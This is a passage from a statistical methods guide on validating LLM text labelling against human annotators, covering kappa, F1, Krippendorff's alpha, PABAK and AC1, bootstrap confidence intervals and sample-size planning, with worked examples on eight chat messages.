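Now suppose the codebook gains 20 labels that nobody uses. The humans' labels are unchanged, but the number of cells rises to 200, so e falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to (14 − 1)/(20 − 1) = 0.684. As more unused labels are added, e approaches 0 and kappa approaches the Micro-F1 of 0.70. A researcher could therefore raise the pooled kappa by adding unused labels to the codebook, without making the annotators any more consistent.

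Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) showed that kappa approaches F1 as the number of shared negatives grows. *F-measure* (Evans, 2025) demonstrates this on a dataset with 227 shared positives, 81 disagreements and 192 shared negatives, where F1 is 0.849 and kappa is 0.675. With 39,992 shared negatives and everything else unchanged, kappa rises to 0.848. The limit matters most when nobody can count the shared negatives. If two people underline passages in a document, for example, there is no definite number of passages that both chose not to underline. Kappa is then undefined, and F1 is the natural substitute.

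The limit also means the choice between pooled kappa and Micro-F1 hardly matters for a long codebook. If two annotators each gave two of Liu and colleagues' 72 codes to every message and had a Micro-F1 of 0.70, their pooled kappa would be 0.69. The gap between the two scores is much wider for a short codebook with common labels.

### Comparing whole sets of labels

Other coefficients treat each label set as a single answer but allow partial agreement. Weighted kappa, which Cohen also devised, measures how similar two answers are instead of only whether they match. For the two humans, the observed agreement is the average similarity of their sets on the eight messages. To find the expected agreement, the researcher pairs each of Human 1's eight sets with each of Human 2's and averages the similarity over the 64 pairs.

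Krippendorff's alpha works in much the same way, but it pools all the annotators' sets and averages over every pair in the pool. For the two humans, that means 16 sets and 120 pairs. Alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for items that some of them skipped, so it is more convenient for a larger team.

Both coefficients need a rule for measuring similarity. Here are five possible ones, applied to the humans' labels. Hamming similarity is the share of yes/no cells on which two label sets match, so it counts a shared "no" as agreement, unlike Jaccard and MASI.

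| Rule for similarity | Observed | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the sets are identical, otherwise 0 | 0.375 | 0.273 | 0.299 |
| MASI | 0.542 | 0.440 | 0.461 |
| Jaccard | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Hamming | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| 1 if the sets share a label, otherwise 0 | 0.875 | 0.822 | 0.831 |

Alpha is slightly higher because it includes a correction for small samples, which shrinks as the number of items grows. The rule makes a much bigger difference. The same sixteen answers give values from 0.27 to 0.83 depending on the rule, so a reported alpha of 0.8 is hard to interpret unless the researcher also names the rule.

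*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a labelled collection of web pages for training language models, uses the most lenient rule. It allows up to two labels per page in each category and counts two annotators as agreeing if they share at least one. Its kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator gives one label or two and which labels they choose. The rule may be reasonable when the second label is an optional extra. For the chat messages, it would count the humans as agreeing on every message except message 8.

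Menzner and Leidner proved in October 2026 that, apart from the small-sample correction, alpha with Hamming distance is a weighted average of separate coefficients for each label. Each coefficient is closely related to Cohen's kappa but pools the annotators' label frequencies. A label's weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is its prevalence across all the annotators. In the example, F and A each have a weight of 0.43, W has 0.375, and E and C each have 0.30. The weighted average is 0.593, or 0.619 with the correction.

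A label that applies to half of the items has a weight of 0.5, and one that applies to 5% has a weight of 0.095, so even complete disagreement on a rare label barely changes the result. A label that nobody uses has a weight of zero, so adding 20 unused labels would leave the weighted average at 0.593, whereas it raised the pooled kappa to 0.684. The proof also means that the Hamming version ignores how labels depend on one another, although that dependence is the main reason to compare whole sets. A researcher who wants to account for it needs Jaccard or MASI.

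### Simulating the chance level

Some scores have no convenient formula for expected agreement, and annotators who assign more labels per item overlap more often by chance. Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-label Annotations*, proposed estimating expected agreement by simulation. Their method repeatedly draws random labels according to how often each occurs in the data and scores these random annotations with the same metric as the real ones. The average score is the expected agreement, which the kappa formula uses to adjust the observed score. The method works for F1, precision, recall and other measures, and makes them easier to compare across datasets with different numbers of labels per item.

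A simple way to correct for chance agreement is to shuffle Human 2's answers among the eight messages. Over all possible shuffles, the average Micro-F1 with Human 1 is 0.25. The adjusted score is (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60, which equals the pooled kappa in this example.

López Cortez and Jacobs (2023), in *The distribution of discourse relations within and across turns in spontaneous conversation*, used the method on real data. Students labelled how 464 pairs of utterances were related, such as whether one explained the other or contrasted with it, and could choose several relations for each pair. The observed agreement was 0.43 on a measure that counts the labels two students shared. A chance level that ignored the labels they did not share was 0.11, giving an adjusted agreement of 0.36. The simulated chance level was 0.21, which lowers the adjusted agreement to 0.27. So about a quarter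 of the apparent agreement beyond chance came from how the researchers estimated chance.

Menzner and Leidner object that a simulated chance level is harder to interpret than one calculated from a formula, and that the method ignores labels that both annotators chose not to assign. The second objection matters only for tasks where a shared decision not to assign a label should count as agreement.

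### Three or more humans

With more than two humans, there are several pairs to average. Three humans make three pairs, and six make fifteen. The manual for GATE, a text annotation toolkit, also describes the alternative of comparing each annotator with the majority opinion of the others.

A mean kappa can hide large differences between pairs of annotators. In *Relevance similarity*, a study of how people judge search results, six evaluators in one group had a mean kappa of 0.387, but individual pairs ranged from 0.136 to 0.713. The five pairs that include the fourth evaluator all score 0.27 or less, while the other ten average 0.47. Five of the evaluators therefore agreed moderately with one another, and the fourth judged the documents differently from the rest.

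Low scores alone do not justify dropping the fourth evaluator, who may have misread the instructions or read them in a way they allow. The researcher has to look at the documents to find out which. Removing people because their scores are low will always raise the agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are better. A validation should therefore report the lowest and highest pairwise kappas alongside the mean, and each annotator's mean if there are enough annotators.

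Agreement also depends on who the humans are. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON*, compared experts with online crowd workers on tasks from management research. Agreement was 0.1 to 0.4 higher among the experts than among the crowd workers. A model that looks as consistent as crowd workers could easily fall short of experts on the same texts.

### High agreement with a low kappa

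Kappa can be close to zero even when annotators agree on nearly everything. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used a model to label the steps in AI research agents' work and the links between them. Three domain experts then marked each label in a sample as correct or not. Pairs of experts agreed 92.6% of the time on average, but their average kappa was 0.067, ranging from −0.014 to 0.233 across pairs.

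Two of the experts checked the same 415 step labels and agreed on 98.8% of them, yet their kappa was −0.006 because they accepted almost every label. The only counts that fit these figures are two rejections by one expert and three by the other, with no label rejected by both. Two people who rejected that many labels at random would also agree 98.8% of the time, so kappa is close to zero.

Both numbers are correct, although people often call this the kappa paradox. The 98.8% is good evidence that the two experts accept nearly all of the model's labels. The kappa shows that they were no better than chance at agreeing on which labels were wrong. It is also very sensitive to small changes, because it rests on only five rejections. If each expert had rejected the same number of labels but they had one rejection in common, kappa would have been 0.40 instead of −0.006. The sample contained too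 few errors to measure whether the experts can recognise them.

The same thing happens when people label texts directly and a category is rare. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who got each yes/no decision wrong 10% of the time. Their kappa-type coefficient averaged 0.63 when a label applied to half of the items and 0.52 when it applied to 20%. Their formula gives 0.25 for a label that applies to 5% of items. The error rate is the same in all three cases, so a low kappa on a rare label doesn't necessarily mean that the codebook defines it badly, and kappas for labels with very different prevalence are not directly comparable.

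If one annotator gives the same answer every time, observed and expected agreement are equal and kappa is 0, no matter how the other annotator's answers vary. This happened in some of the checks for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that tracks harms from AI in social media comments. In those subsets, one of the two annotators always chose the more common answer, and kappa was 0.000.

### What PABAK and AC1 assume instead

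Two other coefficients stay high in such cases because they use a different expected agreement. PABAK, short for prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, sets it at 0.5 for yes/no labels, regardless of how often the annotators say yes. This simplifies to

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

Ríos-García and colleagues report an average PABAK of 0.853 alongside their kappa of 0.067, and call PABAK a more informative measure. But for yes/no labels, PABAK is the percentage agreement (here 92.6%) on a different scale, so it adds no information to that percentage.

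AC1, which Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001, sets the expected agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the prevalence of the label. For a label that applies to 5% of items, this gives 0.095, compared with 0.905 under the kappa-type formula. When a label is very rare or very common, AC1 assumes that annotators rarely agree by chance, while kappa assumes that chance explains most of their agreement.

To see what follows from this, suppose that two annotators ignore the text and assign a label at random, each to the same share of the items:

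| Share of items they label | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.680 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Menzner and Leidner simulated random annotators and found the same pattern. At a prevalence of 20% or 80%, their kappa-type coefficient averaged about 0, PABAK 0.36 and AC1 0.53. They do not regard this as a failure of AC1 or PABAK, because each coefficient measures the distance from a different baseline. Still, an AC1 of 0.90 on a rare label is not evidence that the annotators read the text.

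Unused labels can inflate PABAK and AC1. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators label four sentences with 31 types of bias, 20 of which nobody uses. The kappa-type coefficient is 0.23, PABAK is 0.83 and AC1 is 0.90. Without the 20 unused labels, PABAK falls to 0.52 and AC1 to 0.65, while the kappa-type coefficient stays the same.

Silveira and Siqueira take the opposite view, arguing that lopsided tables are normal in research because a study of agreement succeeds when the annotators match on nearly all cases, so a coefficient that breaks down on such tables is of little use. They computed a range of coefficients for all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 observations, and concluded that the best were AC1 and G, which is the same as PABAK for yes/no labels. But they also used G as the benchmark for judging the others, which made coefficients that behave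 like percentage agreement likely to do well. Their argument is strong for the aircraft engineers' checklist and much weaker for chat messages.

Both positions are defensible, but researchers have to choose before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they could switch to AC1 just because their kappas were disappointing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the risk. Pairs of scientists independently judged 908 comments from reviews of research papers, and the study uses AC1 as its primary measure, citing the kappa paradox on two lopsided yes/no judgements. But it also reports kappa and percentage agreement, so readers who prefer a different baseline can see the result. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports the same three measures. If a paper adds the prevalence of each label, readers have most of what they need to interpret any of them.

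When a label is rare, it is better to collect more items likely to have it than to change the agreement formula.

### Verbal labels for kappa

Researchers often translate kappa into words such as "moderate" or "substantial". Silveira and Siqueira list three scales that authors use for this:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 0 to 0.2 | Slight | Poor | Poor |
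| 0.2 to 0.4 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | Substantial | Good | Excellent |
| 0.8 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

A kappa of 0.35 is fair on two of these scales and poor on the third. Researchers don't always apply the scales consistently. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which had two models rate the work of AI research agents, describes an alpha of 0.629 as "moderate" and 0.711 as "substantial", but both are substantial on Landis and Koch's scale. Ríos-García and colleagues call their PABAK of 0.853 substantial, although a kappa of that size is almost perfect on Landis and Koch's scale. Their kappa from the same judgements is 0.067, which is slight.

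The two humans in the example have a pooled kappa of 0.60, on the border between moderate and substantial agreement. If Human 2 had labelled message 8 F instead of C, kappa would have been 0.73.

In multi-label tasks, the scales also don't account for the similarity rule or the baseline. The humans' agreement is moderate with alpha and MASI, but almost perfect with alpha and the rule that one shared label is enough. Menzner and Leidner consider universal cut-offs particularly inappropriate because a coefficient's possible range depends on the number of annotators and the prevalence of the labels. In their example with 31 types of bias, they calculated how low each coefficient could go if the annotators used each label as often as they actually did but disagreed as much as possible. The kappa-type coefficient could fall to −0.34, but AC1 could fall only to 0.83, which still counts as almost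 perfect agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

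## Putting bootstrap confidence intervals on the scores

Changing one label on message 8 moved the humans' pooled kappa from 0.60 to 0.73. The other scores are just as sensitive, and a researcher who had collected eight different messages would have reported different numbers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a procedure that should capture the true score in 95% of repeated studies. The true score is what the same annotators would get on all the messages the sample was drawn from. A procedure's coverage is the share of studies in which its range actually contains the true score, and some popular procedures have coverage far below 95%.

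Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, informally searched for psychology papers that reported precision and recall or F1 for LLMs, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval.

### The procedure

Repeating a whole study many times would be too expensive. The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. For a dataset of *n* items, the steps are:

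1. Draw *n* items at random with replacement, so that some items come up more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn item, keep the labels of all the annotators together.
3. Compute the score on the drawn items from scratch, as if they were the real dataset.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

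Suppose the first draw from the example gives messages 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 8. For Human 1 and the model, the calculation is:

| Drawn message | Human 1 | Model | Shared labels | Labels assigned in total | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | F | F | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A, E | A, E | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | C | C, F | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | F, A | A | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 7 | W | W | 1 | 2 | 1 |
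| 8 | F | F, C | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 8 | F | F, C | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| **Total or mean** | | | **9** | **22** | **0.75** |

In this draw, micro-F1 is 18/22 = 0.818, up from 0.762 on the original messages, and mean Jaccard is 0.75, up from 0.688. Both rose mainly because the draw left out message 6, where Human 1 and the model share no label.

Eight messages allow 8⁸ = 16,777,216 equally likely draws, which is few enough to count them all. Across all draws, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 0.55 and 0.94 for Micro-F1, and 0.44 and 0.94 for mean Jaccard. A real dataset allows too many draws to count, so the software has to take a random sample of them.

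For Micro-F1, step 3 is quick because the researcher can store each item's true positives, false positives and false negatives once, then add up the counts for the drawn items. *RDMA* (2025), a system that finds mentions of rare diseases in health records, computes its intervals this way, drawing whole documents. Kappa takes slightly more work because the expected agreement changes with each resample.

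Skipping steps 2 and 3 can give an interval with very poor coverage. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (2016), Zapf, Castell and colleagues tested a bootstrap that Krippendorff had proposed for alpha. It draws from a pooled table of label pairs instead of drawing items with all their labels, and it keeps the expected disagreement fixed. In simulations with 100 items, its median coverage was only 60%. The simulations don't show which shortcut lowered coverage more, but the ordinary procedure avoids both.

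### Choosing the unit to draw

The bootstrap draws whole items because the researcher sampled messages, and the labels came with them. The 40 yes/no cells are therefore not 40 independent observations. If a codebook listed every label twice, under two names, its 80 cells would hold the same information as the original 40, but a bootstrap that drew cells would make the interval about 30% narrower.

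Drawing cells can also make an interval too wide. For the humans' Micro-F1, it gives a standard error (the typical distance between a resampled score and the original one) of about 0.12, compared with 0.09 for drawing messages. The error is larger because all but one of the messages have exactly one label that both humans chose, and drawing cells breaks up this pattern. Drawing cells makes no sense for mean Jaccard, because each Jaccard score belongs to a whole message.

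Messages from the same conversation can also depend on one another because they share a user, a topic and a style, so a model that misreads one will probably misread others. In that case, the researcher should draw whole conversations and keep all their messages, which is called a cluster bootstrap. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), which is about analysing conversations turn by turn, recommends this method because drawing single turns would destroy the dependence between them.

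If messages 5 and 6 came from the same conversation, we would resample seven conversations, and each bootstrap sample would include both messages the same number of times. The standard error of mean Jaccard between Human 1 and the model would rise from 0.12 to 0.14, because they agreed less than average on both messages.

The effect grows with the number of messages per conversation or person. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right about 90% of the time, with about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people. Intervals computed as if the texts were independent contained the true value only about 65% of the time. With about three texts per person, ordinary bootstrap intervals still contained it about 92% of the time.

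Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then resamples each chosen person's texts. With 20 people and 30 texts each, its coverage was 94.7%, against 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap. With only three texts per person, its intervals were wider than necessary. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap when there are only a few texts per person and the hierarchical bootstrap when there are more.

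The right unit to resample also depends on how the researcher chose the data. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of how people detect hallucinations (false statements produced by a model) in medical texts, resampled sections to measure agreement between annotators, because the researchers had selected sections for repeated annotation. It resampled whole responses to measure the detectors' performance, which is closer to how someone would evaluate them in practice. Resampling sections for the detectors gave slightly narrower intervals, with ends that differed by at most three percentage points of recall.

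### Drawing annotators as well

The procedure so far keeps the annotators fixed, so its intervals describe how well these two humans and this model would agree on other messages, but not what would happen with other humans.

To include that uncertainty, the researcher can resample the annotators too. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) draws items with replacement, then annotators with replacement, and builds a new dataset from the two samples. This requires every annotator to have labelled every item. The intervals are usually wider, and they apply to similar annotators as well as these ones.

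Two humans are too few for resampling annotators. On the original eight messages, a quarter of the draws would pick Human 1 twice and give a model–human Jaccard of 0.688, a quarter would pick Human 2 twice and give 0.563, and the remaining half would pick each human once and give 0.625. We can learn little about how annotators vary in general from three possible values.

Resampling two human annotators with replacement also causes a problem for human–human agreement, because half of the draws contain the same person twice and leave no pair to compare. Scoring someone's agreement with themselves as 1 would inflate the result, so the researcher should leave such pairs out. With two or three annotators, it is better to keep them fixed, report each pair's score and say that the interval reflects only uncertainty from the choice of items.

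### Comparing the model with the humans

The most important number in a validation is often the difference between model–human and human–human agreement. A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for this difference by computing both scores on the same drawn items and recording the difference for each draw. In the draw above, the model's mean Jaccard with the two humans is 0.688 and the Jaccard between the humans is 0.625, so the difference is 0.063.

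On the original messages, the two averages are equal:

| Message | Model with the humans | Human 1 with Human 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| **Mean** | **0.625** | **0.625** | **0** |

The difference is exactly 0, but that doesn't show the model is as good as a human. The standard deviation of the eight differences is 0.327, so the standard error is 0.327/√8 = 0.116 and the 95% range is about ±0.23 (1.96 × 0.116). The exact percentiles over all possible draws are −0.22 and +0.22. The data are equally consistent with the model agreeing with the humans much less, or much more, than they agree with each other. The researcher should decide separately, and in advance, how large a shortfall would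 be acceptable.

Pairing helps because the model tends to disagree with the humans on the same messages where they disagree with each other. Treating the two averages as independent would give a range of ±0.32. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses the same idea with Krippendorff's alpha. It replaces one human at a time with an LLM and computes alpha for the original group and every altered group on the same drawn items, so that no group gets an easier sample.

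Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap, as researchers often do instead, does not test the difference. Suppose two scores are 0.70 and 0.76, each with a margin of 0.05. Their intervals, 0.65 to 0.75 and 0.71 to 0.81, overlap. If the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about the same as in the example, the margin on the difference is also 0.05, so its interval is 0.01 to 0.11, which excludes 0.

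Overlapping intervals are not evidence that two scores are equal, because small samples give wide intervals that overlap easily. In the example, the interval is 0.44 to 0.81 for agreement between the model and the humans, and 0.38 to 0.88 for agreement among the humans.

### Percentile, BCa and analytic intervals

Taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is the simplest way to turn resampled scores into an interval. The main alternative, BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated"), adjusts the two percentiles to allow for bias and skewness. It estimates the bias from the share of resampled scores below the original score, and the skewness from how the score changes when the researcher leaves out one item at a time. Researchers can also use analytic intervals, which come from a formula and need no resampling.

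Zapf and colleagues compared the percentile bootstrap with an analytic interval for Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that handles two or more annotators. They simulated 81 situations, with 50 to 200 items, three to ten annotators and two to five categories. The percentile interval's coverage was close to 95%, especially with 200 items, though somewhat lower with three annotators than with five or ten. The analytic interval had low coverage in most situations, and increasing the sample to as many as 1,000 items did not fix this. Its formula assumes that the true kappa is 0, which is a poor assumption when annotators mostly agree.

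In the same study, four pathologists rated 50 breast cancer biopsies. For one five-level rating, Fleiss' kappa was 0.74, with an analytic interval of 0.66 to 0.82 and a bootstrap interval of 0.55 to 0.88. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a guide for radiologists, now recommends the bootstrap for this coefficient. However, the simulations did not cover very unequal category frequencies, which are common in multi-label data.

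BCa is not always an improvement. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated results from 19 models on each of 24 imaging tasks. BCa worked well in many settings but failed badly for medians. The "basic" bootstrap, which flips the percentile interval around the original score, usually had the worst coverage. Macro-averaged scores needed more items than micro-averaged ones for reliable intervals. For mean Jaccard or Micro-F1 on a few hundred items, the percentile interval is a reasonable default.

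Precision and recall are proportions, so formulas can work well for their confidence intervals. The best-known formula, the Wald interval, goes 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The model found 8 of Human 1's 10 assignments, a recall of 0.80. The Wald interval for this recall is 0.55 to 1.05, which includes impossible values above 1. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards one half, is 0.49 to 0.94.

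Because F1 is not a simple proportion, a researcher can compute a Wilson interval for pooled Jaccard instead and convert its ends to F1 with F = 2J/(1 + J). For Human 1 and the model, pooled Jaccard is 8/13, with a Wilson interval of 0.36 to 0.82. This converts to 0.52 to 0.90 for Micro-F1, close to the bootstrap's 0.55 to 0.94. *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (2025) derives confidence interval formulas for F scores directly.

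All these formulas treat the assignments as independent. That is reasonable for scores on one label at a time, where each message contributes one cell, but doubtful for scores that pool several labels per message.

### Rare labels and small samples

A draw can leave out a rare label entirely. If a label occurs on *m* of *n* items, a draw misses all of them with probability (1 − *m*/*n*)ⁿ. For large samples, this is about 14% when the label occurs on two items, 5% when it occurs on three and below 1% when it occurs on five. When a draw misses the label, the label's F1 is 0/0, and the researcher has to decide what to do with that draw.

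The decision can determine the whole interval. Both humans assigned W to messages 2 and 7 and to no others, so their F1 for W is 1. About 10% of the draws contain neither message:

| Method | 95% interval for W |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap, counting empty draws as 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Percentile bootstrap, leaving empty draws out | 1 to 1 |
| Bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 0 to 1 |
| Wilson interval for Jaccard, converted to F1 | 0.51 to 1 |

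The second row is the most misleading, because it presents two matching messages as certainty. A bootstrap cannot produce a disagreement that isn't in the sample. The third row uses Anglin's proposed correction, in which the researcher adds four invented items before resampling: a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative. These hardly matter when there are hundreds of real items, but with only eight they keep the interval from shrinking to a single point.

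In Anglin's simulations, the ordinary percentile interval contained the true recall 66% of the time when that recall was 0.95 and only 20 items had the label. Most of the misses occur because the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the interval is then 1 to 1, which excludes 0.95.

In the simulations for F1, the label applied to 10% of the items. With samples of 30 to 100 items, the percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 items coverage was often still below 95%. Adding the invented items brought coverage to about 95% in nearly every case.

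A dataset of 300 messages can therefore give a sound interval for Micro-F1 and a poor one for a label that applies to ten of them. Researchers should report the number of items behind each label's score and decide before labelling how many they need. They should also state their rule for empty draws and use it throughout.

### How many times to resample

The number of bootstrap draws varies widely between published studies. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* gives 300 as an example, *RDMA* uses 1,000, *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* uses 2,000 and *Beyond Majority Vote* uses 10,000. The ends of a 95% interval depend on the most extreme scores, and only seven or eight scores lie beyond each end with 300 draws, compared with 250 with 10,000 draws.

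André and colleagues use 9,999 resamples, the default in the Python library SciPy, and consider it a good general choice. An odd number lets the usual percentiles fall exactly on resampled scores instead of between two of them. They also cite advice that 1,000 is often enough, but that there is usually little reason not to use 10,000, since the computation takes little compute.

More draws only remove the randomness of the resampling. A million draws from eight messages would still give an interval of about 0.55 to 0.94 for Micro-F1. Each draw should contain as many items as the original sample. Draws 40% of that size would make the interval about 1.6 times too wide.

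### Intervals in a real validation

The study of car adverts by Ventirozos and colleagues shows how to report these intervals and how carefully one has to read them. After people had linked the phrases to car features, the researchers gave a Gemini model the same phrases and the same lists of candidates, to see whether it could do the job alone. They computed percentile bootstrap intervals:

| Comparison | Sample | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha with MASI |
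|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 108 tasks | 0.641 [0.549, 0.725] | 0.556 [0.463, 0.642] |
| Human–model | 1,301 records | 0.682 [0.653, 0.708] | 0.679 [0.653, 0.706] |

The human–human interval for kappa is about three times as wide as the human–model one, which is roughly what we'd expect from a sample a twelfth of the size. The alpha intervals don't overlap, while the kappa intervals do, but this may not mean that the model beats the humans on alpha.

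Ventirozos and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because the two rows come from different samples. Only 108 tasks had labels from two humans, while the model's score covers all 1,301 records. They claim only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator.

Their caution is justified, since agreement on this task depends heavily on the mix of records. The model matched the human exactly 82.3% of the time when the human had linked no features, 74.2% when the human had linked one, 34.1% for two or three, and 13.8% for four or more. If the 108 tasks included more records with many links, the humans would score lower for that reason alone.

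If we treat the samples as independent and comparable, the difference in kappa is 0.04 with a margin of about 0.09, so even the modest claim is uncertain and the model could be slightly worse than a second human. A paired bootstrap on the 108 tasks would be a better comparison, and should be possible because the model later labelled all 5,440 records from the human campaign.

The 1,301 records come from only 99 adverts, about 13 per advert, so an interval that treats them as independent may be too narrow. Anglin gives a standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), where *B* is the number of texts per cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. If ρ were 0.1, the car intervals would need to be about 50% wider.

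Ventirozos and colleagues did resample whole adverts in a separate check, in which two other models judged 1,445 of the links. The share of links that Claude Fable 5.2 did not reject was 98.5%, with a confidence interval of 97.8% to 99.3%.

### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval describes only the uncertainty from drawing a limited number of items from a population, and it cannot correct for a sample that differs from that population. If a researcher validates a model on short, clear messages and then uses it on long, rambling ones, the interval may be narrow and still miss the model's score on the long messages. A larger sample of short messages would narrow the interval without fixing this. Ventirozos and colleagues' 1,301 records were a curated subset, so their interval applies to records like those.

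A bootstrap interval also leaves out any systematic error in what the researchers measured. The two judges in the car study saw only the links the model had proposed, so the 98.5% figure doesn't account for features the model missed. The researchers had no human-labelled set to test the judges on, and they warn readers not to treat the figure as precision.

A confidence interval computed with one prompt doesn't apply to another, because changing the prompt can change the score on the same sample. An early prompt told the Gemini model to link only clear matches, and its F1 against the humans was 0.679. The final prompt told it to link every candidate that the evidence supported, and F1 rose to 0.702 on the same records.

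Choosing the best prompt on the validation records also tends to inflate the score, because part of the improvement may be luck with those records. The inflation seems to have been small here, since kappa was 0.682 on the 1,301 records used for tuning and 0.687 on the full set of 5,440. It is generally safer to tune the prompt on one set of items and compute the final interval on another.

Ventirozos and colleagues warn that the behaviour of their commercial model may drift over time. Researchers can guard against this by recording the exact model version and rerunning the model on a fixed set of human-labelled items after every update. If the model changes halfway through a project, the texts labelled before and after the change need separate validations.

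## Choosing the items, the annotators and the sample size

Researchers can narrow the intervals from eight messages only by labelling more, and they can estimate how many they need before paying anyone. But in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) observes that researchers rarely justify the size of their validation samples and often have experts rate whatever items are convenient.

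### How narrow the interval has to be

An estimate is stable when its interval is narrow enough for the decision that depends on it. Suppose a researcher expects a mean Jaccard similarity of about 0.69 between the model and Human 1, and will reject the model if the score could be below 0.60. The interval's half-width, the distance from the estimate to either end, must then be at most 0.09, or at most 0.04 if the cut-off is 0.65.

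The number of items depends on how much the score varies from one item to the next. Human 1 and the model score 1 on four messages, 1/2 on three and 0 on one, which gives a standard deviation *s* of 0.372. For a half-width *h*,

n = (1.96 × s / h)²

A confidence interval with a half-width of 0.10 requires 54 messages, and one with a half-width of 0.05 requires 213, because halving the width roughly quadruples the required sample. The two cut-offs above would require 66 and 333 messages.

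A standard deviation estimated from eight messages is only a rough guide. But Jaccard scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5. Whatever the data look like, 97 messages are enough for a margin of ±0.10, and 385 are enough for ±0.05.

The same figure of 385 applies to simple proportions. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, used it to decide how many query-song pairs people should check. That sample size gives a margin of 0.05 for one overall proportion, but the paper also reports precision for each level of relevance. A level with a quarter of the sample would have only 96 pairs and a margin of about 0.10.

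All these numbers are correct only if the messages are independent. If several come from one conversation, the researcher can multiply *n* by Anglin's correction, 1 + ρ(*B* − 1). With five messages per conversation and ρ = 0.1, the required sample rises from 54 messages to 76. Taking only one message from each conversation avoids the problem.

Comparing the model with the humans needs its own calculation. Suppose the researcher wants to show that the model agrees with the humans at most 0.10 less than they agree with each other. This 0.10 is the non-inferiority margin. The standard deviation of the per-message differences in the example is 0.327. With a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero,

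n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.327 / 0.10)² ≈ 67

The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If the model is really 0.05 worse than the humans, which is still within the margin, the researcher needs 265 messages. Calderon and colleagues suggest roughly 100 items for their replacement test, which is in the same range as these numbers.

### Kappa and rare labels

Kappa takes many more items than Jaccard for the same half-width. A simple large-sample formula gives its standard error as

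SE = √(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − expected)

Estimating kappa takes many items because its formula divides by one minus the expected agreement. If a label applies to 25% of items, the expected agreement is 0.625, so any error in the observed agreement becomes 1/0.375 = 2.7 times as large. If it applies to 5%, the expected agreement is 0.905 and the error becomes 10.5 times as large. Observed agreement is easier to estimate for rare labels, because it is close to 1, but not by enough to offset this larger multiplier.

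The table gives the number of items needed to estimate a kappa of 0.6 to within ±0.10. The third column uses a more accurate variance formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969.

| Share of items with the label | Items, simple formula | Items, 1969 variance | Items that carry the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 123 |
| 25% | 350 | 330 | 83 |
| 10% | 790 | 700 | 70 |
| 5% | 1,560 | 1,350 | 67 |
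| 2% | 3,860 | 3,280 | 66 |

The last column hardly changes once the label is uncommon, because the precision of kappa on a rare label depends almost entirely on how many items carry it. About 70 such items are enough for ±0.10. A label with 2% prevalence appears about four times in a random sample of 200, and roughly one such sample in eleven contains it once or not at all.

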